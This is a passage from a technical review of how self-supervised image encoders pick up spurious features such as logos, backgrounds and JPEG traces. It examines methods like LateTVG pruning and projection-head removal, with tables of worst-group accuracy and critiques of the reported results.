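| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
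|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The supervised network also lost two points on the fish images with people, so these images may be harder. SimCLR lost 1.6 points more than the supervised network, and Barlow Twins lost 5.5 more. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this reliance on people to random cropping, because a person in the middle of a photograph often appears in both crops, and the network can match the crops using the person alone. For CLIP, they point to the task of matching pictures with captions, where text in a picture is often useful.

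In CLIP, removing the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer raised accuracy on images with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original images almost unchanged. This repair works when a few early maps carry most of the spurious signal. That is less likely when the spurious feature is a person, because recognising a person takes more processing than recognising the strokes of printed letters.

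Larger self-supervised encoders seem to represent the core feature more strongly. *A²* (2026) trained classifiers on frozen DINOv2 transformers, using MetaShift images in which every cat was indoors and every dog outdoors. On test images with the contexts reversed, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% with 21 million weights to 68.2% with 86 million and 79.2% with 300 million, then fell to 76.8% with 1.1 billion. The animal and its surroundings predicted the training labels equally well, so the animal must have been fairly prominent in the larger encoders' representations. Cropping to the centre of the image raised the smallest encoder's accuracy by about five points, which suggests that the surroundings caused some of its errors.

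Encoders can also pick up spurious features that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies traces left by the camera and by JPEG compression, which correlate with the content of photographs in common training sets. DINO encoders were less sensitive to these traces than encoders trained with labels or captions, but not immune, since two views of one photograph share its traces. The paper attributes the lower sensitivity to training without class labels or captions. The image alterations used in training may matter as much, since DINOv2 is trained with colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the same combination greatly reduced sensitivity in a supervised ResNet-50.

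They also used linear probes to track the JPEG traces through the five blocks of supervised ResNet-50s. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet images, the traces became easier to decode up to the third block and harder after it. When they made the JPEG settings of the training images correlate strongly with the class, decoding accuracy kept rising through the deeper blocks. The early blocks picked up the traces in both networks, and the training data determined whether the later blocks suppressed them.

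## The final layers of self-supervised networks

If a self-supervised encoder stores spurious information mainly in its late layers, changing how those layers learn should make the encoder more accurate on rare groups. Hamidieh and colleagues based a training method on this idea, late-layer transformation-based view generation (LateTVG). It acts on the encoder's last convolutional layers, which stay in the network after training, rather than on the projection head, which researchers normally remove.

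### How LateTVG works

SimSiam alters only the images. LateTVG also alters the network that processes one of the two views. Each training step has five parts:

1. Make two views of an image, x₁ and x₂, with the usual crops and other changes.
2. Copy the current encoder and set the smallest weights in the copy's late layers to zero.
3. Pass x₁ through the normal encoder and x₂ through the copy.
4. Let SimSiam's predictor, h, guess the second output from the first, and treat the second output as a fixed target.
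5. Adjust the encoder and the predictor to improve the guess, then discard the copy.

If f is the encoder and θ its weights, the copy has the weights

θ̃ = M ⊙ θ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and M is a mask of ones and zeros. For a weight w in layer l, the mask is

M = 1 if l < L, or if |w| is among the largest (100 − a)%

M = 0 otherwise

Here L is the first layer to prune and a is the percentage of weights to remove. With a at 50, the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. The published formula keeps the largest a% of the weights, while the accompanying text says that the method removes a%. The version above follows the text. Training then minimises

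−cos( h(f_θ(x₁)), f_θ̃(x₂) )

*Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, an early version of the work, gives the reason for choosing late layers. Large networks tend to learn an easy spurious feature and memorise the exceptions, and this memorising happens mostly in their deeper layers. Pruning deletes part of what those layers have memorised. An encoder that must match its own pruned copy gains less from memorising there, so it should learn more complex features, including the core ones, in earlier layers.

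This argument concerns memorised exceptions, not the spurious feature itself. Work on prediction depth suggests that networks can often use an easy feature from the early layers on, and LateTVG doesn't prune those layers. Pruning by size also keeps the largest weights, but doesn't ensure that they respond to the bird instead of the water.

### Gains in worst-group accuracy

The table compares ordinary SimSiam encoders with encoders trained by LateTVG. All figures are in per cent.

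| Dataset | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | LateTVG, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 55.8 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1 | 43.4 | 61.4 |
| CelebA | 81.9 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| Waterbirds | 50.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 |

Much of this gain in worst-group accuracy is general improvement. The MetaShift network gets 79.6% in its worst group, so its average must be at least that high, which is 24 points above the ordinary encoder's average. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the new worst-group accuracy is also higher than the old average, though the Waterbirds encoder is still close to chance. Spurious CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the whole gain could have come from more even treatment of the groups, so its 18-point gain is the best evidence for LateTVG.

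The MetaShift figure also depends on picking the best model. Hamidieh and colleagues report 60.3% for the top five models. Another of their appendix tables lists worst-group accuracies that are higher than the average accuracies on three datasets. A single model can't produce this result on one test set, so the two columns must describe different models.

In the early version, LateTVG with pruning lowered worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 27.7% to between 18.6% and 20.3%. The explanation given was that indoor and outdoor scenes are harder to tell apart than cats and dogs, but the later gain on the same dataset casts doubt on this. The figures for the pruned networks are all multiples of 1/59, so the worst group probably had only 59 test images and the drop amounted to four or five of them.

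### Whether the gains locate the spurious features

Hamidieh and colleagues varied the starting depth for pruning only within the last three to five convolutional layers, so their comparison doesn't show that late layers are better to prune than earlier ones. If removing small weights from stage 1 worked just as well, the benefit would come from disturbing one of the two networks, and the choice of layer would hardly matter.

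Even within the late layers, the evidence doesn't favour a particular depth. The table shows the early version's results for Spurious CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| First layer pruned | Weights removed (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.2 |
| 17 | 90 | 39.6 |
| 18 | 50 | 43.8 |
| 18 | 30 | 45.8 |
| 19 | 70 | 41.7 |

Depth and pruning rate change together, so the table can't separate their effects. The four pruned results match 19, 21, 22 and 20 correct answers out of 48. If the worst group had 48 test images, each result differs from the next highest by one image. *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations* chose both settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so the method needs group labels to choose them, though not for training.

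LateTVG doesn't remove the spurious feature from the encoder's output. In the early version, a linear probe could predict the colour in Colored MNIST with 85.9% accuracy after ordinary training and about 82% after training with pruning. For the background in Waterbirds, accuracy was 87.5% after ordinary training and between 81.8% and 89.8% with pruning, depending on the settings. The later study measured the links between groups in the trained encoders' representations and found only a small change. If LateTVG had removed the background, groups that differ only in background should have become much harder to tell apart.

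Networks trained with LateTVG also show little sign of a shift from background to object on Hard ImageNet, a dataset of ImageNet classes whose objects usually appear with strong spurious cues. Researchers hide the object and measure how much accuracy falls, which should be more for a network that relies on the object. The LateTVG networks were less accurate than the base network both on full images and on images with the object greyed out, so their lower accuracy on the greyed-out images may not mean that they rely less on the surroundings. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

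| How the object was hidden | Base network | With LateTVG |
|---|---|---|
| Greyed out | 17.9 | 17.6 to 18.5 |
| Covered with tiles | 21.4 | 22.3 to 25.9 |

When a grey patch covers the object, the drop is nearly the same, so the lower scores mostly reflect lower accuracy overall. LateTVG does slightly better with the tiles, possibly because a grey patch can leave the object's outline visible.

### A layer-by-layer measurement

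*Evaluating and Improving Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Spurious Correlations* (Hamidieh, Zhang and Ghassemi, 2022) made the stronger claim that the later layers of the encoder represent a disproportionate amount of spurious information. The evidence is a single plot in *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, which shows estimates of the mutual information between the output of each convolution and either the class or the colour, for a SimSiam ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST. The estimate for class stays between roughly 0.86 and 0.87 throughout the network, while the estimate for colour falls in the middle layers and rises again near the end.

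The data processing inequality rules out such a dip along a simple chain of layers. In a ResNet, each block's input also bypasses the convolutions, so a real dip could occur inside the blocks even if the network as a whole still retained the colour at that depth.

The estimates themselves are a bigger problem. For the final representation of the ordinary encoder, the paper reports 0.00005 for the information about colour, yet a linear probe on the same kind of representation identified the colour 85.9% of the time. If the two colours are equally common, that accuracy requires at least

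1 + 0.859 log₂ 0.859 + 0.141 log₂ 0.141 ≈ 0.41 bits

which is thousands of times the reported value. After pruning, the estimate jumped to about 0.9 while the probe's accuracy fell slightly. The plot is therefore very weak evidence that spurious information returns in the final layers, and the 2024 paper leaves it out.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this measurement with linear probes for core and spurious features at each layer of a self-supervised convolutional network. Stojnić and colleagues used similar probes to track JPEG traces, but in supervised networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares supervised and self-supervised transformers on ImageNet and finds that the training method strongly affects how much they rely on core and spurious features. It identifies which image patches a prediction depends on, but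 not which layers encode those features.

### Removing the projection head

The layers of a projection head are easier to compare than convolutional stages because they can all have the same size. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) added a head with three layers of 2,048 units to a ResNet-50 encoder, whose pooled output is the same size. They fitted linear probes for the ImageNet classes at each level. After self-supervised training, probes on the encoder's output were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than probes on the head's output. After supervised training with the same kind of head, probes on the head's last layer were more accurate than those on the encoder's output.

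Bordes and colleagues attribute the encoder's advantage over the head to a mismatch between the training task and the later one. To test this, they changed which images SimCLR had to match. The advantage shrank on several tasks when SimCLR matched similar photographs chosen by another self-supervised network. When it matched photographs of the same class, the head's output became better than the encoder's for classifying ImageNet. This is good evidence that the last layer specialises in whatever the matched images have in common, and that its position alone does not make it worse.

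They also trained SimCLR on computer-generated scenes in which they controlled an object's rotation, the colour of the floor, and the colour and position of a spotlight. Each was easiest to decode before the projection head, but the best depth varied. Rotation was easiest to decode at the end of stage 4, and the spotlight's colour at the end of stage 3. The experiment shows directly where a self-supervised convolutional network makes different features available, but none of these features was spurious, because they varied independently of each other.

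Removing the whole head isn't always best. The best SimCLR probe was on the first layer of the head for satellite photographs, a set of artificial scenes, and ImageNet classes with only 1% of the labels available. In a supervised network tested on corrupted ImageNet images, the average error was 58.0% at the first layer of the head, 59.0% at the last layer of the head and 63.3% at the encoder's output.

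Whether removing the head helps with a spurious feature depends on what the two views share. If the crops share the water but not the bird, the head may drop the bird while an earlier representation still contains it. On a dataset like Colored MNIST, colour distortion instead encourages the head to discard the spurious feature, colour, and removing the head could make the colour easier to read again.

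*Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that a good head should filter out information that is irrelevant to the contrastive objective. But spurious features can be highly relevant to that objective, since a background that appears in both crops helps match them. Bordes and colleagues also cite last-layer retraining as evidence that the last layers contain most of the spurious correlation. The retraining work replaced the classification head of supervised networks, so it provides little evidence about projection heads.

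### Uneven weights in deeper layers

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, offer a mathematical reason why the layer below the head can be more useful. Their simplest model has two linear layers, with the first as the encoder and the second as the projection head. Each feature has a strength φ in the training images and a probability α that altering the image scrambles it. The altered images also contain noise with variance σ². If the network has room for the feature, training gives it these weights:

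after the encoder: √c

after the head: c

where c = (1 − α)φ / (φ² + σ²)

The square root arises because training makes the two layers contribute equally to the final weight. Suppose the bird and the water both have a strength of 1, the noise is negligible, and the alterations scramble the bird 75% of the time but never the water. The bird's weight is then 0.5 after the encoder and 0.25 after the head, while the water's is 1 at both points, so the head increases the water's advantage from a factor of two to a factor of four.

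In a network with N linear layers that gives a feature weight c overall, the weight after layer l is c raised to the power l/N, so the imbalance grows with depth. In a simulation with 12 layers, the best layer for a later task was often an intermediate one. This layer was closer to the input when the whole network gave less weight to the feature the task needed.

Both layers of the linear model contain the same features, so a new classification head could in principle recover the bird from either one. The classification head needs fewer labelled examples when the bird's weight is larger relative to the other features. Whitening should have the same benefit without removing the projection head, because it gives every direction the same variance. In this linear case, the whitened representations before and after the projection head differ only by a rotation.

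Holstege and colleagues prove how much an even weighting can help on artificial data that has more noise dimensions than examples. When the spurious feature matches the class 90% of the time and both features have a noise variance of 0.01, their formulas imply that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the spurious one about 0.02. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the spurious feature.

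Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, apply a similar idea during training. They link the failures of contrastive encoders to reliance on the dominant directions of the representation, and train the encoder to spread its variance more evenly. They don't link these failures to a particular layer.

With nonlinear layers, the projection head can lose a feature completely while the encoder keeps it. Xue and colleagues prove this for a small network that processes each feature separately. The encoder loses this advantage over the head if a strong penalty on the weights removes the feature from the encoder too.

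They tested the theory by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs and training a ResNet-18 with SimCLR. In some pairs of views, they removed the digit from one view so that it no longer helped to match the pair. They then fitted linear classifiers to recognise digits from the encoder's output and from the projection head's output. The encoder's advantage grew as they removed the digit more often. They reported an accuracy of 77.0% for a network trained without a projection head and 97.3% for one trained with a head that they removed afterwards.

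A head with no trainable weights also gave 97.3%. It divides the encoder's first output by 1, the second by 1.05, the third by 1.05² and so on. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that uneven weighting explains most or all of the benefit. But the weights fall below 1% by the 96th of the encoder's 512 outputs, so more than 400 outputs have almost no influence on the loss. The head may help mainly by keeping the training task from affecting part of the representation.

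Their tests with spurious features used supervised networks. They trained a ResNet on UrbanCars with and without a projection head, then fitted a new linear classifier to between 2 and 128 images from the rarest groups, which contain only urban cars in country settings and country cars in urban settings. Average accuracy was 82.2% without a head and 86.1% when they trained with a head and removed it. In these groups the background still predicts the class perfectly, but in reverse, so the classifier could have reached this accuracy without recognising the cars.

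A test on ImageNet photographs by Xue and colleagues is more relevant because they fitted the new classifiers to images with randomised backgrounds. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with an extra projection head and evaluated it on image sets that included photographs with random or missing backgrounds. At a given accuracy on ordinary photographs, the representation below the head gave better accuracy on the altered images than the representation above it. It also did better than a network fine-tuned without the head. For supervised networks, this is fairly direct evidence that the layers just before the output can make the object harder to use. An equivalent test of a self-supervised encoder would need balanced probes for both the object and the background, before and after the head.
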